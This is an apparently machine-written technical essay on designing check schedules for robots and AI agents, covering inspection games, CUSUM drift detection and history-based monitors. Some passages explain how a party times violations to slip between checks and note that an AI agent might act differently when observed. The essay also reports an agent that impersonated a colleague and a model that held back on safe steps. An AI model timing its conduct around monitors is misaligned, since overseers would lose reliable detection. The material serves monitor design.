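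For approvals, p is the chance that the person notices a bad request. If someone catches 80% of bad requests when there are five requests a day but only 20% when there are 500, requiring approval for every action makes the dangerous requests more likely to get through. Asking the same person to confirm twice may not help, because the second click can be as automatic as the first.

Remote supervision adds waiting time. Suppose one person supports ten driverless cars, each car asks for help about once every ten minutes, and each request takes 30 s. The supervisor is then busy nearly half the time, so nearly half the requests have to wait, often for 10 s or more. A car at 44 mph travels almost 200 m in 10 s. Each car must therefore be able to reach a safe state by itself, after which the supervisor can help it continue.

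### When a person can be the monitor

A person can be the monitor if there is enough time to notice the fault, decide what to do and act, even after missing a check or two. The warehouse robot's loose arm gives about two hours' warning on average, so an employee who inspects it every few minutes will usually catch the fault. A person can also approve actions in advance if the robot can wait in a safe state and requests are rare enough for the person to consider each one properly.

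No employee can react quickly enough to stop a robot moving at 1 m/s when a pallet is 2 m ahead. An automatic monitor has to stop the robot, whether or not anyone responds to its alert. The employee can supervise that monitor by reviewing its alarms, staging faults to find out what it misses, and deciding when the robot may start again.

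## Harmful acts that fit between two checks

Even a monitor that recognises every fault it observes can miss an act that starts and ends between two checks. Suppose a fault makes the warehouse robot's elbow swing out across the aisle and back while the arm reaches for a shelf. The swing lasts 0.4 s, and the monitor takes one camera image every 2 s, so most swings don't appear in any image.

### The chance of catching a short act

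Let d be the length of the act. If the checks come at fixed intervals and the act starts at a random moment, the next check is equally likely to come at any time from 0 to T later. It catches the act if it comes within d, so the chance is

d/T, up to a maximum of 1.

For the elbow, that is 0.4/2, or 20%.

The monitor could also check at random times with the same average interval. To find its chance of catching the act, divide the act into n short slices, each of which contains a check with probability d/(nT), whatever happens in the others. All n slices are empty with probability (1 − d/(nT))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−d/T) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one check during the act is therefore

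1 − e^(−d/T).

For the elbow, this gives 18%. The difference grows with the length of the act:

| Length of the act (s) | Caught by a check every 2 s | Caught by random checks, 2 s apart on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 100% | 63% |
| 4 | 100% | 86% |

Random checks do worse because they sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps elsewhere. About 5% of the gaps last more than 6 s. To catch 99% of the swings, a monitor has to check every 0.4 s at fixed intervals, or every 0.09 s on average at random intervals. Fixed intervals are the better choice if the timing of a fault doesn't depend on the timing of the checks.

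### Why catching it eventually may be too late

Most faults that cause harmful acts between checks repeat. If each act has an independent 20% chance of coinciding with a check, the monitor catches at least one of ten acts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If checks come at random times, averaging 0.2 per act, the probability is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

That is good enough if each swing only strains a cable that can survive hundreds of them, but not if somebody is standing in the aisle. Suppose one swing in 50 would hit a person. The monitor needs five swings on average to catch one, and by then there is a 9% chance that the elbow has hit someone. If the first swing does the damage, the other nine chances to catch the fault come too late to prevent it.

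A check can also catch a swing too late to stop it. If the elbow reaches the middle of the aisle after 0.3 s and the arm needs 0.2 s to stop, only a check in the first 0.1 s comes early enough. With checks 2 s apart, the chance of that is 0.1/2, or 5%. The monitor only records the other swings it catches.

### When the task keeps time with the monitor

The 89% figure depends on each swing falling at a new random moment between checks. A robot that repeats the same task may break this condition by accident. If it reaches for a shelf exactly every 10 s and the monitor checks every 2 s, every swing comes at the same point between two checks. The monitor then catches either all ten swings or none, and its chance of catching any is only 20%. This effect is called aliasing, and it can also make a swinging crate appear to stand still.

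A slightly different interval between reaches removes the problem. If the robot reaches every 10.3 s, each swing comes 0.3 s later in the monitor's cycle than the one before. Each swing lasts 0.4 s, longer than that shift, so the swings cannot skip past the check, and the monitor catches one by the seventh swing at the latest. But this timing is not a reliable safeguard, because a software update could change it.

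A similar problem can occur when the monitor shares a computer with the robot's control software. If the monitor has low priority and runs only when the processor is free, it may check mostly while the robot is standing still. The log would still show the right number of checks per hour, so an engineer should also compare the time of each check with what the robot was doing then.

One remedy is to divide time into 2 s slots and check at a random moment in each. The chance of catching a single swing stays just under 20%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten is about 88%, even if the task is synchronized with the slots. However, consecutive checks can now be almost 4 s apart. If a slower fault requires a check at least every 2 s, the slots can be no longer than 1 s, which doubles the number of checks.

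### When somebody chooses the moment

An agent can also choose when to act based on when the checks happen. *Imperfect Inspection Games* describes how researchers extended reliability models to this case. Derman studied how to schedule checks for a machine that breaks down at an unknown time. Diamond then modeled an operator who chooses when to break the rules and wants the violation to go undetected for as long as possible.

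*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on illegal sales of hake, a fish. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspectors came frequently and on a predictable schedule as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Extra checks can only help when a machine fails at random, but here frequent visits also gave the vendors more chances to learn the schedule.

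Random visits prevent an agent from timing harmful acts to fall between checks, but they are awkward to staff. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that managers can hardly schedule employees for random times without paying for idle hours, and recommends having a machine, rather than the guards, make the random choice. For an automated monitor, random timing adds almost no overhead.

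### How an inspector should spread a few visits

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections and a larger number of periods to cover. In the basic game, the other side breaks the rules at most once and can count the inspector's visits.

The smallest example has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a violator gains 1 by escaping detection and loses 1 otherwise, and the inspector visits in the first period with probability p. Violating in the first period then gains 1 − 2p on average. A violator who waits gains 1 if the inspector has already used the visit, and otherwise obeys the rules and gains nothing, so waiting gains p on average. The inspector does best by making the two options equal, which gives p = 1/3. Choosing the period by coin toss would be worse for the inspector, because it would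 raise the value of waiting from 1/3 to 1/2.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general solution. With m inspections left for n periods, and with the same gain and loss as above, the inspector should visit now with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m of the n periods. For two inspections in ten periods, s(10, 2) is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) is 1 + 9 = 10, so the probability is 10/56, or 18%. If the other side could not count the visits, it would be 20%. The inspector holds back slightly because using up a visit makes the remaining periods safer for a violator.

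This rule suits monitoring because the inspector can follow it without knowing whether an earlier violation went unnoticed.

Even under the best schedule, a violation in the first period has an 82% chance of going undetected. In this game, the inspected party gains on average by breaking the rules whenever there are fewer inspections than periods. The inspector can do better by publicly committing to the probabilities of inspection while keeping the dates secret. Von Stengel shows that, under this commitment, the inspected party obeys as long as any inspections remain, in a version of the game where being caught is worse for it than obeying.

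If the number of inspections is fixed, nothing deters a violation once they run out. A schedule without a fixed total avoids this weakness. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a "memoryless" inspection plan, whose intervals roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a visit does not depend on how many there have been. The formula 1 − e^(−d/T) applies to checks of this kind.

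### What secrecy gains

Other inspection games measure success by how soon the inspector finds the violation, as Avenhaus and Canty (2005) do in *Playing for time*. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, apply this measure to nuclear sites where a yearly inventory is certain to reveal any violation. They calculate how long a violation lasts on average if both sides choose their best strategy and the inspections are perfect. In months, the results are:

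| Visits between yearly inventories | Violator plans the whole year in advance | Violator can watch the visits and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4 |

The figure of 6 months assumes a visit in the middle of the year. A violation that starts on 1 January then lasts 6 months until the visit, and one that starts just after the visit lasts 6 months until the inventory. Announcing the date of the visit in advance would not increase this maximum.

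Against a violator who has to plan in advance, a secret inspection date shortens the average time to detection to 4.4 months, but only if the inspector chooses the date well. If every date in the year were equally likely, a violation that starts on 1 January would still go undetected for six months on average. Under the best random schedule, the inspection never comes later than about seven and a half months into the year, because the inventory soon reveals any violation that starts after that.

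Keeping inspection times secret therefore helps most when the inspected party cannot react to the inspections. If an AI agent's behaviour might depend on when it is observed, d/T is no longer a safe estimate of the chance of detection. The engineer should use random checks and keep their timing out of the data the agent receives.

### How the IAEA sets its inspection frequency

The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has to find a diversion before the material becomes a bomb. Its 2022 safeguards glossary estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. It corresponds to the hazard onset time for a robot. The IAEA's 2001 glossary also gives standard goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

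| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals applied to countries where the agency had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear material and activities, and it could accept longer times elsewhere. The agency now decides country by country how often to carry out its activities.

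For metal, the goal is several times the conversion time. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and a country needs 10 days to convert stolen metal. By the coverage formulas, if the theft happens on a random day, a visit comes in time with probability 10/30, or 33%. If the thieves know the schedule and act just after a visit, the probability is zero. If visits are random and average one every 30 days, the probability is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%, whatever day the thieves choose. Random visits are therefore 5 percentage points less likely to catch a randomly timed theft in time, but 28 points more likely to catch one planned around the schedule. Most thefts would succeed under either schedule.

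These figures leave out the time needed to transport the metal and assemble the weapon, the agency's cameras and seals, and the response to a detected violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines the "critical time" as the longest time that may pass before detection. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a site with three possible visit dates and one visit, and find that the inspector detects a violation within the critical time in only a third of cases. They add that other countries may take weeks or months to react, far longer than the conversion time. The response time R alone would then exceed H, so no inspection frequency would be high enough to meet the timing condition T + R < H.

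Any schedule also depends on access. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By November 2026, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium for 17 months (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). The 2001 glossary lists denial of access as a possible anomaly in its own right. If a robot's monitor cannot carry out a check, it should likewise count the check as failed and put the robot in a safe state.

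### Making the evidence last

Inspectors do not have to be present when someone opens a container if the container has a seal. The broken seal is still there at the next visit, so a theft that took minutes leaves evidence for months. If a trace lasts for a time m after the act, the chance of catching it with fixed checks rises from d/T to

(d + m)/T, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the robot's shoulder motor stays noticeably warm for 1 s after a violent swing. A temperature reading every 2 s then catches 70% of the swings instead of 20%. A recorder that stores the joint's highest speed until the monitor reads it catches all of them, still at one check every 2 s. A peak-force sensor in the gripper can do the same for a squeeze that lasts 0.05 s.

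The recorder has to sample fast enough. If it takes ten readings a second, it will miss about half of the squeezes that last 0.05 s. Its memory also has to cover the longest gap between checks, which matters most when the checks are random. If checks came at random, every 2 s on average, a recorder that keeps only the last 10 s would lose data in about 0.7% of the gaps.

The record also needs protection. The IAEA's 2001 glossary treats a seal that is missing or shows signs of tampering as a possible anomaly. On a robot, the recorder should store its data where the agent's software cannot change it, and the monitor should treat missing data as a fault.

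Checking the traces can take more work than the visit itself. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, one visit with 84 seals checked gives the same expected detection time as two visits with 50 seals checked on each. The single visit requires fewer checks in total and one less journey. Similarly, a monitor with a recorder can occasionally read the complete record instead of taking many brief looks.

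Checking for traces of a harmful act is useful when damage builds up or a fault is likely to return. But a trace appears only after the act, so checking for it cannot prevent the first injury if, for example, a robot's elbow hits someone.

### Limiting what an unobserved act can do

A limit on speed or force makes each act less harmful, whether or not a check catches it. If the motor drive held the elbow to a quarter of its speed, the energy of an impact would fall to a sixteenth. The swing would also last 1.6 s instead of 0.4 s, which would raise the chance of a check during the swing from 20% to 80%.

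The chance of stopping the elbow in time rises even more, from 5% to 54%. At a quarter of the speed, the elbow takes 1.2 s to reach the middle of the aisle. If half of the arm's original 0.2 s stopping time was delay and the other half braking, the arm now needs only about 0.125 s to stop, so a check in the first 1.075 s is early enough.

Limits on speed and force can both interfere with useful work. The robot would take four times as long over each reach, and a gripper too weak to injure a hand may also be too weak to hold a heavy crate. The operator could apply the speed limit only when people may be near, but that requires a reliable way to detect them. Some harmful acts, such as nudging a glass bottle off a shelf, also take hardly any speed or force.

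### Blocking the act

An interlock physically prevents an action unless a condition holds, without waiting for a monitor's decision. The gripper's jaws could lock mechanically while they carry the crate's weight and open only once a shelf supports it. The robot then could not drop the crate in mid-air between two checks, even if its AI model sent the command to open the jaws. For the elbow, a pressure mat in the aisle could detect when someone is standing on it and cut power to the shoulder motor, while a brake holds the arm in place.

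The locking jaws work without any timing calculation, but the size of the mat depends on one. If a person steps onto the mat while the elbow is moving, the arm takes 0.2 s to stop, so the mat has to extend far enough that nobody can reach the elbow's path in less time than that.

An interlock also covers only the conditions its designer thought of. The jaws would open as soon as a shelf took the crate's weight, even if the shelf was the wrong one or was too weak to hold the crate for long. To catch mistakes like these, the robot still needs a check before it lets go.

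An interlock can also fail without anyone noticing, like the robot's bumper switch, and it then no longer blocks anything. A recorder can reveal a broken mat long before the mat's next test by logging any shoulder movement that occurs while a camera shows someone on the mat.

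## Harm spread over many steps that each look safe

Every step an agent takes can pass its check and the result can still be dangerous. A recorder or an interlock can deal with a harmful act that happens at a definite moment, but this kind of harm has no such moment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that the risk often stays ambiguous until the robot has strayed far from its intended course.

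Harm can build up over many steps in two ways. The first is drift, where a small error grows or repeats, such as a gripper loosening or a robot's route moving a centimetre closer to a packing table every day. The second is combination, where harmless steps become dangerous together, such as when a robot pours two cleaning products into one bucket, or puts down boxes one at a time until they block a fire exit.

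Checking single moments more often solves neither problem. Suppose a crate normally slips 2 mm in the warehouse robot's gripper during a lift, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and the monitor raises an alarm above 3.5 mm. If a screw works loose and the average slip rises to 2.5 mm, only 2.3% of lifts exceed the limit, so the alarm takes 44 lifts on average. Measuring each lift ten times would barely help, because the readings would be nearly identical. Lowering the limit to 2.5 mm would reveal the loose screw within about two lifts, but it would also cause a false alarm on 16% of normal lifts.

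When harm comes from a combination of steps, checking more often may not help. Bleach and acid cleaner can both look much like water, so even a camera that takes a thousand images a second shows only a robot pouring liquid into a bucket. To detect the danger, the monitor needs a record of what happened earlier.

### Adding up small deviations

For drift, the memory can be a single number. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of deviations that are too small to matter individually. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the version for single readings. Let y be a reading's distance from the normal average, in standard deviations. After each reading, the monitor updates the total C:

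C = max(0, previous C + y − k).

It raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the engineer wants to detect quickly, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. While the gripper works normally, y averages zero, so the allowance pulls C back towards zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, C rises by 0.5 per lift on average.

In this series, the screw works loose after the fourth lift and h is 5:

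| Lift | Slip (mm) | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

The alarm comes at lift 10, although no reading has come near 3.5 mm. The total, C, has been above zero since lift 5, so the trouble began around then. From the six lifts from 5 to 10, the monitor can estimate the new average slip as 2.0 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 5.4/6) = 2.7 mm.

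The published figures for the average number of readings before an alarm show how much the running total helps. Both tests here react to shifts in either direction, and the single-reading test uses a limit of three standard deviations:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Each reading judged alone | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
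| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Most of these numbers come from the textbook. The CUSUM figure for the smallest shift comes from tables by SAS, a statistics software company, and the single-reading figure beside it follows from the textbook's formula. For a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM is about four times as fast as the single-reading test and raises fewer false alarms. For a shift of three, it is slightly slower, which is why, according to the textbook, engineers often run both tests at once.

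These are averages, and some delays will be longer, so an average delay of 10.4 lifts would not be good enough if a loose gripper could drop a crate on someone within 15 lifts.

After a repair, the monitor can start C at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 readings.

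### When the change is gradual

The table assumes a sudden shift that stays the same size. Suppose the gripper instead loosens gradually, and the average slip grows by 0.005 mm per lift. Ignoring random variation, C stays at zero for the first 50 lifts and passes 5 at lift 82, when the average slip is 2.41 mm. Random variation tends to make the alarm come earlier. A monitor that checks each reading separately has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by lift 94, because the slip keeps growing until single readings cross the limit too. If crates fall only when the slip reaches 6 mm, which takes 800 lifts, either test gives plenty of warning. CUSUM is most useful when a small shift persists and does damage for as long as it lasts.

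The monitor also needs a fixed reference. Suppose the robot plans each day's route from the previous day's, and each route passes 1 cm closer to the packing table. If the monitor compares only consecutive routes, it never raises an alarm, though after 60 days the robot passes 60 cm closer to the table than at the start. The monitor should compare each route with the one an engineer approved.

A sensor that drifts can hide drift in the machine it measures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that gradual sensor faults are particularly difficult because the readings stay plausible while the safety margin shrinks. If the slip sensor reads a little lower each week as the gripper loosens, C may stay at zero. An occasional measurement with a different instrument would reveal the difference between the sensor's reading and the actual slip.

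### Trading the interval against memory

A monitor that combines readings over time can check less often. Suppose the robot makes one lift a minute. Judging each lift on its own detects a one-standard-deviation shift after 44 minutes on average and raises a false alarm about every 6 hours. A CUSUM, which keeps a running total of deviations, takes 42 minutes using only every fourth lift and raises a false alarm about every 31 hours.

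The saving applies only to small shifts. If the screw falls out and the slip rises by three standard deviations, the first monitor takes 2 minutes to detect the change and the second takes 10. A simple limit on every lift protects against such large shifts and takes little effort to add.

The monitor can also use its memory to decide when to look. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) analyses a two-threshold rule that uses past readings to decide whether to take the next one. For a similar detection delay, it needs far fewer readings than skipping them at random. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that with normally distributed readings and moderate false-alarm limits, such a rule can halve the number of readings while staying within 10% of the best possible delay. This resembles a self-triggered monitor, except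 that the next check depends on accumulated evidence as well as on how fast the machine can move.

### How fast any test can be

Quickest-change detection theory gives a limit on the delay. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms, and let D be the evidence that one reading supplies on average after the change (its Kullback–Leibler divergence). When false alarms are rare, no test that relies only on past readings can have a worst-case average delay much below

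ln γ / D readings.

Gary Lorden posed this problem in 1971 and proved that CUSUM reaches the limit as false alarms become very rare (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024, a review of his work). Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure (*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions*, 2024). Both results assume the engineer knows how the readings behave before and after the change.

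For normally distributed readings that shift by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so each of the gripper's readings supplies 0.5 units of evidence. The delay formula is only approximate at ordinary false-alarm rates, but it predicts well how much the delay grows when false alarms are made rarer. In SAS's table for shifts in one direction, raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the average time between false alarms from 931 readings to 2,553. The formula predicts that the delay will grow by ln(2,553/931)/0.5, or 2.0 readings, which matches the table's increase from 10.4 to 12.4.

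Detection delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them very rare adds little delay. Suppose 20 robots each make 500 lifts a day, and the monitor runs five CUSUM tests on each lift. At h = 5, it would raise about 108 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day would increase the average delay from about 10 lifts to about 20.

Halving the sensor's random variation turns a shift of one standard deviation into a shift of two, which quadruples D and cuts the limit to a quarter. Halving the interval between readings helps less, because γ has to double to keep the same number of hours between false alarms, and that adds 1.4 readings to the delay. The average delay falls by 43% rather than 50%, and only if the extra readings are independent.

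*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same theory to detect when a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or piece of a word) after that point provides an estimated 3.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the lower limit on the detection delay is about 1.3 tokens. A robot's sensor readings may well be less informative, but the calculation is the same.

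### What a monitor must remember about combinations

A running total of deviations cannot detect a dangerous combination of steps, because no reading deviates from normal. The monitor needs a record of everything that could make a later step dangerous.

The state of the scene is part of that record. In *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of simulated household robots, software checks safety conditions against the current state immediately before each action. One hazard is an electric blender in a sink, and in the safe plan, the robot moves it to the countertop before continuing. If a camera can see the blender, the monitor doesn't need a record of who put it there. The same is true of the fire exit, as long as the monitor checks the width of the remaining gap, not just whether the next box has a free spot on the floor. If the exit must stay 1.2 m wide and is now 1.4 m wide, a box that takes up 0.3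 m of that width should go elsewhere.

Other conditions are invisible or out of view, so the monitor has to keep totals of amounts used, such as the solvent a robot has sprayed in a closed room. It also has to record what the robot left open or switched on, such as a gas valve in the next room. The record must cover every person and robot that can change the scene, since five robots could block an exit by each putting one box in front of it.

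A robot's own memory may not contain these facts. *Goal2Skill* (2026) describes a system for robot arms that records earlier changes and verified results, even for things now out of the camera's view. It chooses what to keep based on the remaining steps of the plan. That is sensible for finishing a task, but the system may leave out a gas valve that has nothing to do with those steps. The monitor's safety rules should determine what the monitor records.

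### A rule over the whole history

Suppose a cleaning robot may pour up to 500 ml of any approved cleaning liquid into a bucket, provided nobody is within 1 m. That is a rule for each step. A rule over the whole history could forbid any pour that brings together products that must not mix. To apply it, the monitor keeps a list of what each bucket has held since its last rinse. After a pour from one bucket into another, it adds the first bucket's list to the second's:

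| Step | Rule for each step | Record before the step | Rule over the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour 200 ml of acid cleaner into bucket A | Allow | Both buckets clean | Allow |
| Mop the washroom from bucket A | Allow | A: acid cleaner | Allow |
| Pour 200 ml of bleach into bucket B | Allow | A: acid cleaner | Allow |
| Pour bucket B into bucket A | Allow | A: acid cleaner; B: bleach | Block |

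The last step passes the first rule because it involves a small amount of approved liquid and nobody is nearby. It would also pass a rule based only on bottle labels, because neither bucket has a label. The history rule blocks it before any chlorine forms.

The monitor needs only the two lists, not a video of the whole morning. But if a cleaner borrows bucket A for an hour, the list is no longer reliable, and the monitor should treat the contents as unknown and require a rinse before the next pour.

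### Where errors enter long runs

The most detailed evidence on how errors persist comes from software agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced the earliest error behind each of 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating AI agents answering questions or writing programs. In the larger of its two datasets, with 88 runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. The paper also cites a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

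In 72% of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7 runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, yet no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same problem came back in another form. If a monitor blocks the cleaning robot's pour but the robot's plan still lists bucket A as empty, the robot may likewise try again with another bottle.

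One example in the paper, from a different dataset, shows how ordinary steps can combine badly. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The study estimated that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but it did not rerun the agents to test this. An AI model did the annotation, and no human checked its labels. In the 88 runs, the model placed the start of the error within one step of an earlier human label 59% of the time. The study involved no robots, and almost no run changed anything outside the agents' own workspace.

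*HELM* (2026) offers similar evidence from simulated robot arms. Its annotators examined 83 failed episodes by OpenVLA. In 41%, the robot acted inconsistently with a part of the task it had finished too long ago to appear in the short history that the model receives. In 33%, it took an infeasible or wrong action without checking it, and in 26% it continued from a state that an earlier failure had spoiled. Some episodes had more than one of these problems. Giving the model a longer history did not eliminate these failures.

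### Detecting failure in long robot tasks

The same image can be normal or alarming, depending on what came before. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object on a table, which is expected before a grasp but indicates a missed grasp if the robot has already tried to lift it. Its monitor uses a world model to predict what should follow from the robot's movements, and a second network scores the sequence of predictions so far.

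They tested it on three sets of simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, fell as the tasks got longer:

| Average length of a successful run (steps) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 253 | 94% |
| 1,484 | 80% |
| 8,557 | 78% |

Length may not be the only reason for the drop, because the longest tasks also required the robot to move around a house. The figures also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers reported the alarm setting that worked best. At 78%, a monitor might miss 22% of failures and raise false alarms in 22% of successful runs, which is far above the *RESCUE* break-even limit for failures that waste only time.

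On real robot arms, memory clearly improved scores. A version that judged each moment separately scored 0.50 to 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. The main version, which used the whole sequence, scored 0.87 to 0.93 in three of the four set-ups.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a similar advantage in simulation. Replacing a detector that judged each step alone with one that remembered earlier steps raised balanced accuracy from 76.5% to 84.3% with OpenVLA, and from 74.3% to 88.8% with π0. The detector with memory also reached 91–97% on a real arm, but its alarm settings allowed false alarms in 15–25% of successful runs.

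General-purpose AI models can also use the history of earlier steps, but they are slower and often too cautious. When Park and colleagues had a vision-language model judge each step from the earlier images, its balanced accuracy was 71.2% and it took 2.3 s per step, compared with 0.001 s for their detector.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models choose a safe response, identify the risk and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model overall, did all three correctly in 56.1% of cases with a single image and 61.5% of cases with a sequence of two to eight images. The two formats used different cases, so the gap doesn't measure the value of memory. The model held back in 42.1% of the sequences that showed it was safe to proceed, and wrongly proceeded in 3.4% of those that called for caution.

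The images in that test came from generated video. *CAPSafe* (2026) used a text-only simulator and found that strong models accurately recognise unsafe single actions when they have enough context, but still struggle to complete long plans safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that safety tests for robots are still concentrated in simulated households. There is little evidence yet on combinations that build up over a working day in a real warehouse.

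### Combinations nobody has listed

A history rule catches only combinations that somebody thought to forbid. Fifty cleaning products make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to assess, before counting surfaces, temperatures or the order of mixing. The engineer can instead allow only combinations that someone has approved and have the robot ask about the rest. That blocks unknown dangers, but it also blocks many harmless mixtures, and the requests may cause approval fatigue.

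False alarms add up across rules as they do across checks. If 100 independent rules each wrongly stop 0.1% of runs, together they stop about 10%.

Errors in the record build up in the same way. A monitor that overlooks one pour in 100 has a 39% chance of missing at least one in 50 pours. A longer memory cannot correct this, because the missed pour was never recorded. Rinsing the buckets after every job corrects it by letting the monitor start again from a state it can verify. Giving each product its own bucket, with a spout that fits no other, prevents many of the mixtures without any record.

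## Writing and testing a complete checking schedule

A working agent can cause sudden, brief and gradual harm within the same hour, so its schedule has to combine the methods for all of them. An engineer can build one in seven steps:

1. List the hazards. For each one, write down what could start it, what harm would follow and which safe state the agent can reach.
2. Estimate the hazard onset time under the worst realistic conditions.
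3. Subtract the response time, and divide the rest by the number of checks the monitor needs to detect the fault reliably. This gives the longest safe interval.
4. Calculate the cheapest interval from the cost of a check, the fault rate and the cost of a fault.
5. Use the shorter of the two intervals. If step 3 leaves no time at all, change the machine.
6. Add a check before every act that nobody could undo in time.
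7. Deal separately with acts that can fit between two checks and with harm that builds up over many steps.

If a check costs almost nothing, step 4 gives an interval close to zero. The engineer can then run the sensor at its normal rate, as long as that meets the limit from step 3. If a fault costs only money, there is no safety limit, and step 4 alone sets the interval.

### Three worked schedules

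Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 0.5 m/s in aisles with people. With allowances for reach and sensor error, its laser scanner has to detect a walking person within 0.19 s. The scanner takes a reading every 0.05 s, so the robot can wait for three readings in a row and still stop in time.

Checks at $1 each were too expensive for the arm that works loose. If a program reads the joint's sensors instead, at a hundredth of a cent per check, the cheapest interval falls from 8.5 minutes to 5.1 s. A limit of one dropped load per 100,000 hours allows intervals of up to 7.2 s, or 5.6 s if the engineer also counts the 0.8 s the robot needs to set its load down. The cheapest interval is within that limit, so the program runs every 5 s, which costs about 7 cents an hour.

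Suppose an AI agent runs a chemistry laboratory, planning experiments and operating the pumps and heaters. One reaction gives off heat at 60 °C and becomes uncontrollable at 100 °C. If the cooling fails, the mixture warms by 2 °C a minute at first, and the rate doubles with every further 10 °C, so it reaches 100 °C after 6.8 minutes. It takes 2.1 minutes to reach the alarm level of 65 °C, and flooding the mixture with cold liquid takes another 2 minutes. That leaves 2.65 minutes for readings, or 53 s each if the monitor waits for three. Assuming a constant rate would wrongly give 20 minutes to reach 100 °C and more than five minutes per reading.

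The third agent controls the cooling of a server room. Suppose the room is at 25 °C when the chillers stop and then warms by 1.5 °C a minute. It will reach the servers' limit of 40 °C in ten minutes. The backup cooling takes four minutes to start, so three readings must fit into the remaining six minutes and can be two minutes apart. A room more densely packed with servers might warm by 5 °C a minute and reach the limit in three minutes, before the backup was running. No checking interval would be short enough to prevent that, but a tank of chilled water might help.

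| Hazard | Assumptions | Longest safe interval | Cheapest interval | Interval chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: a person walks up | Robot at 0.5 m/s, person at 1.6 m/s; range 2 m; braking 2 m/s² after 0.3 s; allowances 0.493 m; three readings | 0.06 s | Near zero | 0.05 s |
| Robot: the arm works loose | One fault per 50 h; mean warning 2 h; response 0.8 s; $0.0001 per check; $10,000 per dropped load; at most one drop per 100,000 h; no missed faults | 5.6 s | 5.1 s | 5 s |
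| Robot: the label scanner misreads | One failure per 50 h; $100 per hour undetected; $1 per check | None | 1 h | 1 h |
| Laboratory: a reaction overheats | Heating rate as above; alarm at 65 °C; response 2 min; three readings | 53 s | Near zero | 10 s |
| Laboratory: a balance drifts | One fault per 200 h; $50 of spoiled work per hour; $20 per calibration | None | 12.6 h | 12 h |
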